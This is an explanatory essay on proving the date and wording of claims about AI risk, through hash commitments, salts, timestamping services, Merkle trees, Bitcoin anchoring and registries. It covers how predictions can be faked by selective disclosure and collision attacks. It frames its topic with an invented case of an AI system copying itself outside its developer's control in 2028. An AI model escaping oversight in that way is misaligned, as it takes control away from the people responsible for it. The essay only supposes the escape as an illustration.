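# Timestamps, sealed predictions and registries: proving when claims about AI risk were made

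## What a dated claim has to prove

Some claims are valuable only if their author made them early enough. A forecast of an accident shows foresight only if someone made it before the accident, and a promise does not restrain people who can quietly reword it later. For centuries scientists have looked for ways to let a stranger with no reason to trust them check when they made a claim and whether its wording has changed since. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasters, testers and the companies that build AI models make many claims about danger, and much of the value of those claims depends on their dates.

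In an invented case, an AI system copies itself in 2028 onto computers outside its developer's control and keeps running there for a month. A researcher, Ines Moreau, then posts a paragraph that she says she wrote in March 2026. It forecasts that this will happen by the end of 2028 and describes the method the system will use. If her claim is true, she saw something that most of her colleagues missed, and people should probably listen to her next warning. A sceptic who has never met her can doubt five things.

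| What the sceptic doubts | The failure, if the sceptic is right | What answers the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| That the text existed in March 2026 | Backdating: she wrote it later and put an earlier date on it | A timestamp from someone other than her |
| That the text is unchanged | Silent editing: she wrote something in 2026 and has since altered it without saying so | A hash, an archive snapshot or a public log |
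| That she wrote it | Passing off: the words are somebody else's | Her name inside the text she sealed |
| That it was her only forecast | Selective disclosure: she made twenty and shows the one that came true | A registry that lists them all |
| That the forecast could have failed | Vagueness: almost any event would have fitted the wording | Careful wording; no technical tool helps |

People often confuse backdating, silent editing and selective disclosure, and preventing one does little to prevent the others. A backdated text has a false date, while a silently edited text keeps the true date of an older version. In selective disclosure, the date and wording are genuine, but readers are misled by what is left out, as when a forecaster shows only one of her twenty forecasts.

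### The tools

A hash (in full, a cryptographic hash) is a short string of letters and digits, always the same length, that a computer calculates from a file. Anybody who puts the same file through the same public formula gets the same string. Change one comma in the file and the string comes out completely different, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file. Cryptographers compare it to a human fingerprint, as Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, did when they announced that a games console had told them who would win. They published only the hash of their forecast so as not to influence the voters, or so they wrote. (The forecast was a trick, meant to expose a weakness in an old hash function.)

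Moreau could have used a hash commitment. In March 2026 she would hash her paragraph and publish only the hash. In 2028 she would publish the paragraph, a step called the reveal, and anyone could recompute the hash and compare. If the forecast were short, a reader could discover it before the reveal by hashing thousands of likely sentences until one matched. To prevent this, she would add a salt, a run of random characters, to the paragraph before hashing it, and publish the salt with the text at the reveal.

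If the hash sat only on her own web page, though, she could have put it there last week. She needs a timestamp, which is evidence from someone other than the author that a file existed by a certain time. It shows the latest date she could have written the text, but not the earliest. The evidence can come from a company that signs and dates hashes, or from a crowd. In January 2011, a user posted the hash of a secret prediction on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The post, *A sealed prediction*, appeared under the name Quirinus_Quirrell, after a Harry Potter character. Readers at once copied the hash into their own comments so that the author could not swap it for another. One joked that the copiers might all be the author's spare accounts, and concluded that everyone should keep a copy. The concern was valid, because witnesses are only as good as their independence from the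 person making the claim.

The same thread shows why the text behind a hash should include its author's name. A second user claimed to have made a prediction with the identical hash the day before, then retracted the claim as a mistake. A hash alone doesn't identify who made it. Another reader advised starting the sealed text with "I" and the author's name. The advice was meant to prevent a different kind of cheating, but it also protects against someone copying Moreau's hash, because the revealed text would begin with her name.

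An archive snapshot is a dated copy of a web page saved by an outsider. The best-known collection is the Wayback Machine, run by the non-profit Internet Archive. Unlike a hash, a snapshot does not require the author's cooperation or knowledge. On 25 May 2020 Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, told reporters that he had written the year before about "the possible threat of coronaviruses". Full Fact's *A 2019 Dominic Cummings blog post was recently edited* (2020) compared archived copies of the post and found that a passage about a laboratory accident with the SARS coronavirus had appeared between 8 and 15 April 2020. According to the site's own index file, the edit was made on 14 April. The post did date from 2019, so it had been silently edited rather than backdated. Online Journalism Blog's *How Wayback machine and a sitemap file was used* (2020) traced the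 earliest copy to 31 March of that year, about three weeks after the date on the post, and found no mention of "coronavirus" in a copy from October. A source in the prime minister's office told the BBC that the original had linked to the article from which the new passage came. That softens the charge but does not support his claim to have written about coronaviruses in 2019.

Archives save pages only when they visit them, so they can miss an edit made between two visits. A public log, also called an append-only log, avoids this problem. It is a shared record that people can add entries to, but nobody, including the operator, can change or remove an entry without others being able to detect it. It works like a bound ledger with numbered pages, of which many people hold copies.

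A registry is a list on which people file dated claims or study plans before they know the results. Medical researchers file their trials this way, and filing hypotheses and an analysis plan before collecting data is called preregistration. Registries are the only tool here that helps with the fourth doubt, and only if people have to file there and cannot withdraw entries. *Sealed predictions* describes a website for sealed forecasts built by George, a pseudonymous AI worker. George refused to let users delete forecasts because they could then seal many similar claims and later erase the ones that failed. The site also reveals each claim automatically on a date its author chose, so a forecaster cannot hide a failed prediction by never revealing it. But Moreau could still open a second account or keep her other nineteen forecasts somewhere else. George also concedes that the operator, who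 holds the keys, could read sealed claims early.

None of these tools makes a vague claim testable. Moreau could hash and timestamp "AI will become harder to control" as easily as her actual forecast, and the seal would be equally valid. Her forecast is testable because it names an event, a threshold (a month) and a deadline. It would be better still if she had named someone to judge borderline cases. Sealing can make the problem worse, because readers who would have objected to a vague public forecast in 2026 can't see a sealed one until its author chooses to reveal it.

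### Sealed claims before computers

In the seventeenth century, a natural philosopher who had made a discovery but wanted time to perfect it could publish it as an anagram, then reveal the solution if a rival appeared. Robert Hooke printed four anagrams in an appendix to a book of 1675. One read *ceiiinosssttuu*. He later gave the solution as *ut tensio sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force", now called Hooke's law of elasticity. The letters are in alphabetical order and allow some 605 million arrangements, so a rival had little chance of working out the law, while anyone could check the solution in a minute. The anagram was essentially a hash commitment on paper. According to the British Society for the History of Mathematics' *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics*, Hooke used anagrams partly because he had come to distrust the register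 of discoveries at the Royal Society, London's scientific academy.

Unlike a modern hash, an anagram could fit more than one claim, so a dishonest author could wait and see which came true. In 1610 Galileo circulated an anagram encoding his mistaken claim that Saturn consisted of three bodies. The astronomer Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a statement that Mars had two moons. Biagioli (2012), in *From ciphers to confidentiality*, points out that Kepler had already made that guess in print that year. In 1668 the mathematician John Wallis asked for an international standard so that nobody could read into a cipher what its author had not meant.

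Biagioli describes the people who received these anagrams as "time-stampers, not evaluators". They had to have received the claim but did not need to understand it. Institutions soon took over this role. A Royal Society catalogue entry, *Discoveries in anagrams*, records that the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens asked the society in 1669 to keep anagrams of 14 propositions to secure his priority. The French Academy of Sciences took in its first sealed note, or *pli cacheté*, in 1735 and still accepts them. Under its *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), the notes establish the date of a discovery with certainty without publishing it. A clerk writes the date and a serial number on the envelope, in a special register and on the receipt. An author may deposit two notes a year and can withdraw a note unopened, but the register keeps the date of the withdrawal. After a hundred years the Academy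 may open any notes that remain.

Sealed notes can work very well. The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, a soldier in the French army, deposited one on the mathematics of random motion with the French Academy of Sciences in February 1940 and died a few months later. The Academy opened it in 2000, and mathematicians recognised him as a pioneer of the field. But Pour la Science (2013) reports that authors asked for only a small fraction of the more than 16,000 notes deposited between 1735 and 1983 to be opened or returned. In 1903 the physicist René Blondlot claimed to have discovered a new radiation, N-rays, and he and others rushed to deposit notes on it. The rays did not exist. None of the authors ever asked the Academy to open their notes, and nobody had reason to press them because nobody wanted to dispute priority over a false discovery.

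A sealed claim can be correct even if its author never opened it. Hooke left two of his four anagrams unsolved, and one of them held the correct principle of the masonry arch, which is that it should stand in the shape of a hanging chain turned upside down. A reader who sees only the sealed version cannot tell whether it holds a correct principle like Hooke's or an error like N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that does not exist.

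### Two meanings of precommitment

The word "precommitment" is confusing here because people use it both for fixing what one said, which a hash commitment does, and for binding oneself to act. The LessWrong poster of 2011 combined the two in one sentence, saying that the hash would keep the prediction from looking "obvious in hindsight" and would strengthen a "precommitment to write an article about it later". The hash achieved the first purpose, but nearly eight years later a reader observed that the poster had still not revealed the prediction, let alone explained it.

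Philosophers mostly mean the second thing. The standard example is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens when he hears them sing. Verbeek (2007) gives the social theorist Jon Elster's definition, in which a person commits herself when she acts now to remove some of her later options without adding any. She needs to do this because her preferences can reverse as a temptation gets close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a woman who always plans to save for retirement but, each time the moment comes, prefers one more small indulgence.

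By Elster's definition, a hash does remove one option, because Moreau can no longer pass off a different text as the one she sealed. She can still do anything else, including say nothing. Similarly, if an AI company publishes a promise to stop training a model if tests show it to be dangerous, an archived copy lets outsiders prove what the company promised. The company can still break the promise when a test result is bad and a competitor is about to release its own model. Only a law, a contract with penalties or an outsider with a veto would take that option away.

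### Why AI risk strains both

Secrecy is the first difficulty. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic's statement (2026) dates the discoveries only to "recent months" and stresses that the companies told the US government promptly. *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明* (吕, 2026), a brief for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the companies are withholding their methods and the dates of discovery for now. They have good reasons to do so, but the public cannot check how promptly they told the government. It knows only that the discoveries existed by 2 December, when the government alluded to them in its own announcement. A salted hash with an independent timestamp from the day of discovery would let either company prove the timing later without revealing anything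 now.

Even then, the claimant still has to reveal the claim, and some claims are too dangerous ever to reveal in full. Moreau's paragraph describes how an AI system could escape, and publishing it in 2028 might teach others how to cause a second escape. If she had hashed the forecast and the method separately, she could have revealed the forecast and shown the method only to someone the sceptic trusts. This has to be done in advance, and few people think of it in time.

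A claim about AI risk may take years to test. In that time, forecasters may lose files and salts, websites may close, and readers may forget that a hash was posted. A binding promise has to hold that whole time, even if management or attitudes change.

Finally, the people who make these claims usually have something to gain from them. As George puts it, being able to say "I predicted this" brings money or standing. For a forecaster, that can mean readers, grants or a hearing from governments. A company that announces an alarming ability in its own model is also advertising the model. None of this makes a claim false, and the people with the most at stake are often the only ones who know enough to make it. But their word that they wrote it in 2026 is not enough, and a sceptic is entitled to ask about the other nineteen forecasts.

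## What a hash and a timestamp can prove

A hash commitment fits on one line. The author picks a salt, joins it to her text and publishes

c = H(salt + text)

where H is the hash function, the plus sign means writing one string straight after the other, and c is the hash that everybody sees. The usual choice for H today is SHA-256, a public standard that turns a file of any length into 256 bits, which people write as 64 letters and digits.

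Cryptographers want two properties from such a scheme. Hiding, which protects Moreau, means that someone who sees only c cannot feasibly work out the text behind it, even with a shortlist of candidates. Binding, which protects her readers, means that she cannot feasibly find a second text, with any salt, that gives the same c.

Without a salt, a hash does little to hide a short forecast. Suppose Moreau had sealed one sentence, "An AI system will escape its developer's control by the year X, with a probability of Y per cent". If X is one of 50 years and Y one of 100 percentages, only 5,000 sentences are possible. An ordinary laptop computes millions of hashes a second, so a reader who guessed her wording could try all 5,000 in a fraction of a second. A thousand alternative wordings would raise the total to five million, which would still take only seconds.

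Adding a random salt of 128 bits, or 32 hexadecimal characters, prevents this kind of guessing. The salt has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 340 trillion trillion trillion. A reader who guessed Moreau's text exactly would still need the salt to confirm it, and a machine trying a billion billion salts every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Moreau must now keep the salt as well as the text. If she loses it, she can't prove that the hash came from her text, since she is no better at guessing the salt than anyone else.

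She should also announce the length of the salt when she publishes the hash. Otherwise she can choose afterwards where the salt ends and the prediction begins. Suppose the sealed string is "58310412 AI systems will escape by 2030". With the salt 583104, the prediction is that 12 AI systems will escape, and with the salt 5831041, it is that 2 will. Both match the published hash because the string is the same. Fixing the length at 32 characters prevents this.

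### Who vouches for the date

A hash on its author's own website has no trustworthy date. For example, the page where Stevens and colleagues published their election forecast gives a publication date of 30 November 2007 and a latest modification date of 24 March 2009. Both dates are presumably honest, but readers have only the researchers' word that the hash didn't change in between.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), by two cryptographers at the American research company Bellcore, starts with a "digital safety-deposit box", in which a service records when it receives a client's document and keeps a copy. This arrangement has four faults. The service can read the document, long files are expensive to send and store, the service may lose or garble its copy, and it may lie about the date to oblige a client. Sending only a hash solves the first two problems.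 If the service then adds the time to the hash, signs the result digitally and returns it, the client can check the date immediately and the service need not store anything. (A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key.) The service could still sign a false date.

Most commercial timestamping works this way, despite the remaining fault. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known to engineers as RFC 3161, sets out the standard form. The client sends a hash and the name of the hash function to a time-stamping authority. The authority returns a signed token containing the hash, the time, a serial number and a label for its security policy. It must not examine the hash beyond checking its length, and it must leave the client's identity out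 of the token, so Moreau still has to put her name in her text. The time can be precise to a fraction of a second.

A token is trustworthy only if the authority keeps its signing key secret. A thief who copies the key can sign a token today with any date he likes, and Adams and colleagues conclude that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, including the genuine ones. They suggest two optional safeguards, an audit trail of every token the authority has issued and a second token from a different authority. The standard does not set overall security requirements for running an authority, and leaves clients to read each authority's policy and decide whether it is good enough.

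Haber and Stornetta wanted to stop even a dishonest service from issuing false timestamps, so they made each certificate depend on the customers before and after it. Suppose Moreau is customer 500. Her certificate contains her own hash and the time, the hash, time and identity number from customer 499's request, and a hash of the linking data in customer 499's certificate. Once the next request has come in, the service tells her who customer 501 is. A sceptic who suspects that she bribed the service can ask customer 501 for a certificate, which should contain Moreau's hash, then go on to customer 502, or back to 499, until satisfied.

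The timestamping service cannot prepare a certificate dated next year, because the certificate would need hashes that customers have not yet sent. It also cannot backdate a new text to last year, because the customers whose requests would have come just before and after it already hold certificates that do not mention it. The only remaining way to cheat is to invent a chain of fake customers so long that even the most persistent sceptic would give up checking it.

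If a timestamping service prints a hash from its chain in a newspaper, anyone who wants to alter an earlier link undetected has to alter the copies in libraries too. *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), a post on the computer-science blog Decentralized Thoughts, reports that the company Surety has run such a chain since 1995. The post includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with the then-current hash circled in red in the *New York Times*.

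Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service, which addresses the worry on LessWrong that the people who copied the sealed prediction were all its author under other names. Moreau's hash seeds a random-number generator, whose output picks, say, 100 witnesses from a public directory of users. Each witness signs the hash with the date. Moreau cannot pick her friends as witnesses, because the witnesses depend on the hash, and changing the hash means changing the text. Even if half of all users were willing to lie for her, she would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ versions of the text before one happened to pick only liars. If nine in ten were corrupt, a thousand witnesses would still be more than enough. The weak point is the directory, because someone who can open a million accounts under false names can make the corrupt share as large as he needs.

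### A million files, twenty hashes

Printing a newspaper line for every customer would be impractical, because there may be a huge number of trivial transactions to timestamp. Haber and Stornetta's second paper, *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), written with the mathematician Dave Bayer, solved this with a hash tree. The structure is now called a Merkle tree after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, who had used it earlier for a different purpose.

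Someone with a million files only has to publish one hash to cover them all. They hash each file, then put the hashes in pairs and hash each pair together, which leaves half a million hashes. Repeating the pairing and hashing reduces the million to a single hash, called the root, after twenty rounds, because 2²⁰ (1,048,576) is just over a million.

To prove later that her file was among the million, Moreau needs only the twenty hashes that hers was combined with, one for each round, and a note of whether each was on the left or the right. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 640 bytes. A sceptic hashes her file, combines the result with the first of the twenty, combines that result with the second, and so on, then checks that the final result matches the published root. The sceptic doesn't need the other 999,999 files or any help from their owners. A proof for two million files would need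 21 hashes.

Changing a comma in any of the files would change the root. The tree also spreads the interest in keeping the root safe, since everybody with a file in it relies on the same 32 bytes. What it lacks is any order among the files, which is why Bayer and colleagues kept the simple chain for things like laboratory notebooks, where the sequence matters. (Public logs add a further proof, that today's tree still contains yesterday's.)

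### Bitcoin as the newspaper

Bitcoin, the digital currency, keeps a public record that suits this purpose. Its computers group payments into blocks, about one every ten minutes, and thousands of people hold copies of the whole series. Each block begins with an 80-byte header, which contains the hash of the previous header, an approximate time and the root of a Merkle tree of the block's payments. To add a block, a participant has to vary the header until its hash falls below a threshold, which takes an enormous number of attempts. Rewriting an old block would mean repeating that work for that block and every block after it.

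Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, announced OpenTimestamps in 2016 as a free way to put a hash into this record. Servers combine all the hashes submitted within one second into a tree. They then combine the roots of these trees, and a single Bitcoin transaction puts the result in a block, so one transaction can cover any number of files. The user keeps a small proof file that lists steps such as "put these bytes in front and hash again". A verifier repeats the steps and checks that they end at a genuine block header.

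Todd's sample proof covers a file containing the words "Hello World!". The steps lead from the file to a payment, then through eleven more hashes to the header of block 358,391, which Bitcoin's participants created on 28 May 2015. The hash of that header starts with seventeen zeros, and finding it took on the order of a hundred billion billion attempts. Todd estimates that a block's time is very likely right to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day, even if a sizeable minority of participants try to falsify it. That is much less precise than a signed token, but precise enough for judging a forecast for 2028.

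The method scales easily. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*, Todd stamped all 750 million files in the Archive's collection, so each file needs a path of about 30 hashes. Dozens of companies use OpenTimestamps, according to slides from a 2025 talk at SFSCON, a free-software conference in Italy.

Users can easily overlook that the timestamp they first receive is incomplete. A block takes time, so the file at first only names a "calendar" server that should supply the rest later. If Moreau saves that file and forgets it, her proof in 2028 depends on whether somebody is still running the server. Todd's program contacts two calendars by default to lower the risk. A day later she can run the upgrade command, which fetches the missing steps, and from then on she needs only her text, her proof file and a copy of the Bitcoin headers.

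### A latest date and an earliest date

All these methods show only the latest date a file could have been created. Haber and Stornetta attributed this limit to the delay between writing a document and stamping it. If that delay can be any length, a timestamp is evidence only against backdating.

According to Bayer and colleagues, an author who wants to prove that a document existed before some moment must cause an event that others can observe, such as printing its hash. To prove that it was written after some moment, the author must include something that nobody could have predicted before then. A kidnapper who photographs a hostage with the day's newspaper is using the second method. A digital document can include the morning's headlines, the hash of the latest Bitcoin block, or a number from a public source of randomness such as drand, a network of computers that jointly publish random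 values. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern links to drand in notes on timestamping.

The earliest date a forecast could have been made seldom matters, because an older forecast is more impressive. That date matters when somebody claims that something is recent, for example that a company ran a safety test on this month's model and not on last year's. Pasting today's random number at the top of last year's results dates only that line, so the number has to affect the content. If it determines which 200 of 10,000 questions the tester puts to the model, the tester could not have produced those answers before the number was published. Haber and Stornetta saw the same possibility for telephone calls and stock trades, where each one could include a hash from the one before, making the stamp part of the event.

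### One hash, twelve presidents

Everything so far assumes that nobody can find a collision, which is a pair of files with the same hash. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and co-authors showed how to produce collisions in MD5, then among the most widely used hash functions. Many practitioners were not worried, because the colliding files were random-looking junk.

Kelsey and Kohno (2005), in *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack*, described how someone could use collisions to fake a prediction. Functions like MD5 and SHA-256 read a file block by block and keep a running summary, called the state, which changes with each block. The last state is the hash. If two files reach the same state at some point and are identical from there on, they have the same hash.

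An online code-breaking exercise, Cryptopals' *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack*, walks through the method for someone who pretends to have foreseen all 2,430 results of a baseball season:

1. Before the season, generate a very large number of different states.
2. Pair them up, and for each pair find two blocks that bring both to the same state. Half as many states remain. Repeat until there is one, which gives a funnel with many mouths and a single spout.
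3. Choose a total length for the document, and publish the hash that follows from the spout. This is the "prediction".
4. After the season, write down the real results.
5. Try filler blocks after the results until one leads into any mouth of the funnel.
6. Add the blocks that lead from that mouth down to the spout. The finished document has the hash published before the first game.

The funnel makes this take less computation than searching for a matching document from scratch, and every doubling of the number of mouths halves the work in step 5. The cheat does not have to foresee any of the possible outcomes, but does have to explain why the document ends in a run of gibberish. A salt of unlimited length would provide an excuse, which is another reason to fix the length at 32 characters and to distrust anything in a revealed text that does not read as plain language.

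Stevens and colleagues carried out a less general attack in practice. They made twelve PDF files that each named a different winner of the 2008 US presidential election and all had the same MD5 hash. Ten of the names were public from the start, including Barack Obama and John McCain, and the researchers kept two hidden so that they would have something to reveal. They used chosen-prefix collisions, in which the attacker takes any two different beginnings and computes filler that brings both to the same state in the hash computation. Everything after the filler must be identical in both files. Twelve files took eleven collisions, because each collision merges two groups of files into one. Each took less than two days on a PlayStation 3 and one desktop computer.

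Each PDF contained only one name, with the filler in an image object that did not appear on the page. Somebody who inspected every bit of a single file could not have told that eleven others had the same hash. A timestamp would not have helped either, because the researchers showed that one digital signature on the hash was valid for all twelve files. Even if an honest authority had issued a correct token in November 2007, the forecast would still have been a fraud. The standard by Adams and colleagues already advised authorities to refuse a hash made with a function they know to be weak.

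SHA-256 withstands the trick for two reasons. The first is its size. A collision is easier to find than a match for one particular hash, for the same reason that 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likely, while it takes many more to find someone who shares yours. Brute force finds a collision in an n-bit hash after about 2 to the power n/2 attempts. For MD5, with 128 bits, that is 2⁶⁴, which is within reach even without Wang's shortcut. For SHA-256 it is 2¹²⁸. The Nostradamus funnel doesn't get around this, because even with 2⁸⁴ mouths, which would be impossible to build, step 5 would still need about 2¹⁷² attempts.

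The second reason is that nobody has published a shortcut for the complete function. SHA-256 scrambles each block in 64 steps, and cryptographers measure progress by how many of those steps an attack can cover. According to *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (2026), the record stood at 31 steps for more than a decade. During 2026 researchers produced an actual colliding pair at 36 steps and designed attacks on 38 and 39 steps. The 39-step attack would take about 2¹⁰⁹ computations, far more than anyone can carry out, and it leaves 25 steps uncovered. Each added step can also make an attack much harder. One team found that the method that had worked at 38 steps was worse than brute force at 39. Still, the record rose by eight steps in one year after a decade without progress, which is a good reason not to assume SHA-256 will stay secure forever.

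A short plain-text prediction is also harder to forge than a PDF. Haber and Stornetta pointed out that a forger needs collisions between meaningful documents, which are rare. Of all possible strings of N bytes, only about one in 128^N is acceptable English. A PDF has plenty of room for hidden filler that a forger could vary to find a collision, while three plain sentences after a short salt have almost none.

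### Keeping a proof alive

Moreau needs her proof to last two years, but others need theirs to last far longer. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), a standard also known as RFC 4998, is meant for archives that must keep signed documents for 30 years or more. Few signature keys last that long. As an example, it lists the signature scheme RSA as valid until 1998 with 768-bit keys and until 2008 with 1,024-bit keys. Retiring a key can also invalidate old tokens. Under RFC 3161, they stay valid if the authority records an innocent reason for retiring the key. If it leaves the reason out, verifiers have to treat every token it ever signed with that key as invalid.

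A timestamp can remain good evidence after the method behind it fails, if someone timestamps it again before then. Suppose a new timestamp from 2030 covers one from 2026, and someone breaks the 2026 signature scheme in 2035. The old timestamp must have existed in 2030, when nobody could forge one, so its date still holds. The new timestamp has to cover both the document and the old timestamp. Haber and Stornetta had the idea of restamping in 1991, but they proposed covering only the old timestamp, and corrected this the next year with Bayer. With their first version, if the hash function fails, a forger can look for a different document that matches the old timestamp, and the new one will support the fake as well as the original.

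Gondrom and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of renewal. When a signature scheme or key is weakening, an archive can hash the old timestamps and timestamp them again without opening any files. When the hash function used to build the tree is weakening, the archive has to rehash every original file with a stronger function. So anyone with a copy of Moreau's token can renew it against a weak signature, but only Moreau can renew it against a weak hash, because only she has the sealed text.

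Results that Anthropic published in July 2026 suggest that a timestamp's signature is likelier to fail before its hash. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a new attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which had survived two years of expert review. The model worked for about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in the field. The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematical structure and cuts the expected work of recovering a key at the smallest size from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The model also made the best attack on a shortened version of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, 200 to 800 times faster. That attack covers only seven of AES's ten rounds, and timestamps don't use AES. Each result cost roughly $100,000 in computing. Neither affects any system in use,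 because nobody had yet deployed HAWK and the AES attack is still far from practical.

The model achieved much less against hash functions. Anthropic mentions gains of under tenfold on attacks against SHA-1, an older function, and Poseidon, a specialised one, and reports nothing against SHA-256. A tenfold gain on SHA-256 would reduce the work needed to find a collision from 2¹²⁸ operations to about 2¹²⁵, which would make no practical difference to sealed forecasts. This contrast is expected, because signature schemes of this type rest on one structured mathematical problem and a single overlooked symmetry can remove most of their strength, whereas hash functions are designed to have little structure to exploit. One round of experiments can't settle the matter, however, and Anthropic was still working on the hash attacks.

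If someone broke a widely used signature scheme, they could forge timestamp tokens for any date in the name of an authority that relied on it. An outsider could not tell old tokens from new forgeries unless someone had renewed the old ones in time or the authority's own records had survived. Haber and Stornetta's random-witness scheme would fail in the same way, because the witnesses' signatures are its only evidence. Their linked chain would still be reliable, because its dating depends on hashes and the newspapers in libraries, not on signatures.

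OpenTimestamps proofs would also remain valid if signatures were broken, because every step from the file to the block header only hashes or joins bytes. Bitcoin uses signatures to authorise payments, so a break could let thieves empty accounts and could drive participants away, making Bitcoin a poor place to anchor new files. But the old headers would still be available, since thousands of machines already store them and all the headers since 2009 total less than 100 megabytes.

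A broken hash function would threaten every kind of timestamp, but some commitments more than others. To exploit a collision, where two texts have the same hash, an author has to prepare both texts before committing to either. A commitment made before anyone could compute collisions therefore stays sound until someone can find a new text that matches an existing hash, which is much harder.

Moreau can have the precision of a signed token and the durability of the Bitcoin record by getting the token first, then stamping it and her text together with OpenTimestamps. If the authority's signature scheme is broken in 2029, a sceptic can still verify that the token existed in March 2026, which proves the date unless someone had already secretly broken the scheme by then. The December 2026 announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI shows that a break can be months old before the public hears of it.

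## Why a genuine timestamp can still mislead

Moreau's signed token and Bitcoin proof would show that her forecast of an escape existed in March 2026. But she could also have sealed a second forecast that afternoon, saying that no AI system would escape before 2030. In 2028 she could reveal whichever forecast looked right and delete the other, and the timestamp she showed would still be genuine.

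A genuine timestamp can mislead when someone posts many predictions and then deletes the wrong ones. The Twitter account @FifNdhs did this with the 2014 football World Cup final between Germany and Argentina, according to IBTimes' *'FIFA Corruption' Twitter Account, Predictions Are Fake, Screenshots Reveal* (2014). The account posted predictions several hours before the match on 13 July, and by late that evening five tweets remained. One accused FIFA, football's world governing body, of corruption. The other four correctly predicted that Germany would win 1–0 in extra time with a late goal by Mario Götze. The account gained more than 45,000 followers, and many fans took the tweets as proof that somebody had fixed the match. But other users had saved earlier screenshots, which showed that the owner had tweeted a long list of possible outcomes.

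Sports Illustrated's *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (2014) describes a safer way to fake a prediction, which it credits to another sports site. The faker posts every possible outcome from a locked account, deletes the wrong guesses, then unlocks the account. Strangers can't read a locked account, so they can't screenshot the wrong guesses before they are deleted. A forecaster who posts hashes gets the same protection without locking the account, because a hash hides the prediction.

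In *Multiple testing, evidence, and football*, the statistician Lumley (2014) noted that none of the four events was unlikely on its own. Lumley would count a tweet as good evidence of foresight only if many people had shared it before the event, or if the event was extremely unlikely, like Germany's 7–1 win over Brazil in the semi-final.

### What one hit is worth

Suppose a skilled forecaster gets 60% of a certain kind of question right and a guesser gets 10%. If each seals a single forecast, the skilled forecaster is six times as likely to be right. A reader who thought one in ten such people was skilled should, after seeing one person's forecast come true, raise the probability that this person is skilled to 40%.

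If each of them instead seals 22 forecasts on separate questions and shows only one that came true, the guesser has a 0.9²², or just under 10%, chance of missing all 22, and so has a hit to show about 90% of the time. The skilled forecaster almost always has one. A hit is now only 1.1 times as likely from the skilled forecaster as from the guesser, so it should raise the reader's probability that the forecaster is skilled from 10% to 11%.

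| Forecasts each person seals | Chance that the guesser has a hit to show | Chance that the skilled forecaster has one | Odds in favour of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 6 to 1 |
| 2 | 19% | 84% | 4.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 41% | 99% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 65% | almost 100% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 22 | 90% | almost 100% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 50 | 99.5% | almost 100% | 1.005 to 1 |

Usually the reader doesn't know which row applies, and even a little suspicion greatly weakens the evidence. If there is a 10% chance that the author sealed 22 forecasts and a 90% chance that she sealed one, a hit is worth about 3.6 to 1. If the chances are even, it is worth 1.6 to 1. An honest forecaster who sealed one text therefore gets less credit for a hit because other people might have sealed many.

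Covering one question is easier still. If it has ten possible answers, ten seals guarantee a hit.

Lumley's allowance for improbable events works for tweets, which take effort to write, but much less well for hashes. A guesser needs about 2,300 seals for a 90% chance of hitting a one-in-a-thousand event, and a short program can produce them in a fraction of a second. Even a detailed forecast offers limited protection. If it specifies ten details and each has ten plausible values, there are ten billion versions. A laptop could hash them all overnight and combine them in a Merkle tree, so that one published root covered every version. The guesser would later reveal the version that came true, along with the 34 hashes that connect it to the root.

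Every OpenTimestamps proof contains hashes like those 34, because the servers combine files from many users, and nobody can tell from the proof whether the other files belong to strangers or to the author. A proof file that Moreau kept to herself is therefore no evidence of how many forecasts she made. A hash she posted under her own name in March 2026 is better evidence, provided that she reveals one salt and one text that match it directly.

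### Reading silence as bad news

But a skilled forecaster who had sealed 22 forecasts would have about 13 hits and no reason to show only one. If readers knew that 22 existed and saw only one, they could guess that the others had missed. Two economists built a theory on this kind of reasoning in 1981, and later economists call it unravelling.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a seller with a closed box of 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many it holds. He may say nothing, or something vague like "at least six", but he may not lie. Suppose buyers would pay for an unlabelled box as if it held the average, 50. Sellers with more than 50 apples would then label their boxes. Buyers would realise that the remaining unlabelled boxes held 25 on average, so sellers with 30 or 40 would start labelling too.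 This continues until only an empty box has no label. By the same logic, "at least six" means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Grossman concludes that even a monopolist cannot mislead buyers who reason this way.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can report or conceal each one but cannot misreport it. Milgrom proves that if the buyer responds sensibly to every possible report, the salesman always discloses everything that matters to the purchase. He acknowledged that the proof assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Moreau's readers cannot do. He suggested studying the case where nobody can check how much data the salesman has, but did not do so himself.

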